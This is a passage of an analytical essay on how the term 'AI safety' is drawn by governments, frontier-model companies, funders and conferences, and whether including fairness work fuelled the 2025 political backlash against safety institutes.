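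ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that the consortium dropped "Safety Institute" from its name in May 2026 and would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI. At the same time, NIST (2026) restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security, one of the subjects that people worried about catastrophe care about most.

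According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the centre now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Outsiders therefore can't easily find out what the government now tests for. A foundation that had tied its funding rules to the American institute's definition in 2023 would now be relying on a body that no longer publishes its research.

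The international network of such institutes has moved in the same direction. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, although members such as Canada and Japan still had national AI safety institutes. The new name describes a method, so governments that disagree about which harms matter can all belong. But the name can't be used to decide whether a bias audit counts as safety work, because a bias audit is also a measurement.

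### What companies test, and what can stop a release

Companies that develop frontier models describe their safety tests in system cards, long reports that accompany new models. They define safety broadly in these reports. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, Anthropic reported tests for political and discriminatory bias in the section on safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, included a section on fairness and bias among its safety evaluations, with results on BBQ, the benchmark about stereotypes. Google DeepMind had also presented BBQ results as evidence of safety, a practice that Ren and colleagues criticised.

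Both 2025 cards put the tests for catastrophic risk in a separate section, Anthropic's on its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's on its Preparedness Framework. The separation matters because those frameworks set out what the company must do if a result is worrying, as when Anthropic had to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4. A bad score on BBQ would have been embarrassing and might have led the company to retrain the model, but the framework didn't require a response.

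On paper, these companies count fairness as safety, but their most binding commitments are close to the definition of safety as preventing catastrophe. One way to judge how seriously a company takes bias is to ask what score would delay a release and who would decide. The fairness evidence is often slight, and Desai and colleagues found that it may consist only of accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark.

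Political bias has had more attention. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a study of it in the autumn of 2025, a few months after Trump's order. The order gave companies that sell to the federal government a reason to publish such studies, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had reported a test of political bias before the order.

The way companies organise their staff is a less reliable guide to where they draw the line than their reports are. When Google moved most of an ethics group into Trust and Safety, it put ethics and one sort of safety under the same managers. But trust and safety teams mainly deal with abuse of products, so the move didn't bring the ethicists together with people who study loss of control. Neither a merged team nor a separate one protects a subject if the company loses interest in it. OpenAI had a separate "superalignment" team for the risks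 of much more capable systems, but broke it up in May 2024 after its leaders left.

### Where a fairness toolkit could get money

Funders' rules are more useful to applicants than speeches, because funders have to reject some applications. Four programmes show the range. Two are British, the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund. techUK (2025) describes the second as supporting tests of how well AI systems resist misuse and remain under human oversight. The third is a group of ten philanthropies that Harris announced in her London speech, with an initial commitment of $200 million. The fourth is a $40 million call for "technical AI safety research" that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, opened in February 2025. Its 21 research areas included jailbreaks, deception and the inner workings of models, but not fairness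 between groups.

| Programme | What it set out to fund | What it would probably do with a fairness toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness Innovation Challenge | Social and technical solutions to bias and discrimination | Consider it: this is the programme's purpose |
| AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund | Tests of safeguards and human oversight | Reject it, unless the toolkit also showed how someone could misuse a model |
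| The ten philanthropies | Workers' rights, transparency, preventing discrimination, and rules for responsible use | Consider it, especially if it came with a plan to help people who face discrimination |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | Technical research on risks from advanced AI | Reject it, but consider an experiment that used bias to test a method for finding hidden behaviour |

The verdicts in the last column are inferred from each programme's stated scope. They suggest that a programme's title is a poor guide to what it covers. Open Philanthropy used "AI safety" without qualification for a call that did not cover fairness, while the philanthropies that Harris praised in a speech about AI safety described their aims as rights, transparency and innovation in the public interest. A toolkit's developers could waste weeks applying to every programme that uses the words "AI safety".

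Open Philanthropy's call for technical research included a group of research areas on model transparency. An explainability proposal to find features inside a language model would have fitted well, but one to produce a heat map for radiologists would not. Governance work was ineligible because it wasn't technical research, but Open Philanthropy supported it through other grants.

Conferences have less reason to be strict, because accepting a fairness paper doesn't take money away from work on biological weapons risks. They sort papers mainly to match them with suitable reviewers. The 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had one category for "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations" and another for interpretability and explainable AI. NeurIPS, another of the largest, put fairness, interpretability,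 privacy and safety together under "social and economic aspects of machine learning".

Papers on fairness toolkits and papers on deceptive models go in the same ICLR submission category. This shows only that the organisers thought the papers might need similar reviewers, or that neither subject was big enough for its own category. Counting every paper in the category as safety research would give a high figure, but leaving the category out would miss much of the work on alignment.

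### Did breadth cause the backlash?

Before the 2025 changes, some people warned that a broad label would turn conservatives against AI safety as a whole. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (June 2024) compared "AI safety" to "election integrity", which everybody claims to support but defines differently.

The prediction had some basis. Google's Gemini had recently produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black, and Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, told Albergotti that there was a "purposeful confusion of terms", which he thought helped people who were "obsessed with the DEI stuff" to get their way inside bureaucracies. Solana accepted that reducing existential risk was a real and separate activity. He therefore fits the argument, as someone who might have tolerated a narrow safety programme but disliked a broad one.

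Much of what happened in 2025 fits the argument. British officials singled out bias, and American officials attacked diversity and "woke" AI while keeping tests for chemical and biological weapons. The British case is the best evidence, because work on weapons and loss of control continued with plenty of funding after the government removed bias from the institute's remit.

But people also attacked the word "safety" itself, and some of them had other complaints, such as too much regulation. In Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Fortune (2025) reports that he also called for less regulation. A politician who thinks rules will slow American companies has as much reason to oppose a rule about biological weapons as one about loan models, and possibly more, since the biological weapons rule would apply to the most valuable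 companies.

The planned job cuts at NIST that month are also hard to blame on fairness work. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that they were expected to affect more than half of the staff of CHIPS for America, which subsidises semiconductor factories. A former Commerce official told Axios that being "allergic" to the word safety would leave the government knowing less about the world's most powerful models. That loss of knowledge would matter to people worried about catastrophe, but the cuts seem to have been part of a much wider attempt to shrink the agency.

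Lutnick's statement about the renamed centre suggests the same thing. He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". "Censorship" probably refers to rules about bias and misinformation. But national security is the usual justification for the narrow kind of safety work, so he might still have been suspicious of a programme that dealt only with weapons and cyberattacks.

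A proper test would compare two safety bodies under the same government, one that covered bias and one that never had. Nobody has made that comparison, and NIST removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its agreement at the same time, so that change doesn't show how either would have fared alone. The closest example of a narrow approach is perhaps California's 2024 bill on catastrophic harm. It had nothing to do with diversity, yet technology companies and investors fiercely opposed it before the governor vetoed it. This is only one bill, in a state run by Democrats, but it does show that leaving out fairness isn't enough to prevent industry opposition.

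Britain's reasons for the name change are also less clear than they first appear. A Labour government made the change a few days after the Paris summit, where Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration. Kyle may have wanted to please Washington, but he told Parliament that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. The timing doesn't show which motive mattered more.

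The record supports a limited version of the argument. Including bias gave opponents an easy target, and dropping it may have helped one institute protect the rest of its work. But the record doesn't support the stronger claim that safety would have escaped attack if fairness researchers had stayed out. A funder that depends on government partners might reasonably keep fairness in a separate programme to avoid giving opponents that target, but this would be a political decision, and it could look wrong after the next election.

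That may happen soon in the United States. In *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, Dille (2026) reported in November that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, wanted the incoming Congress to set AI safety standards. It also hoped for more attention to consumer protection once Democrats take the majority in January. Industry support for some safety rules doesn't fit a simple contest between companies and safety advocates. NPR had already identified more than two camps in its September guide.
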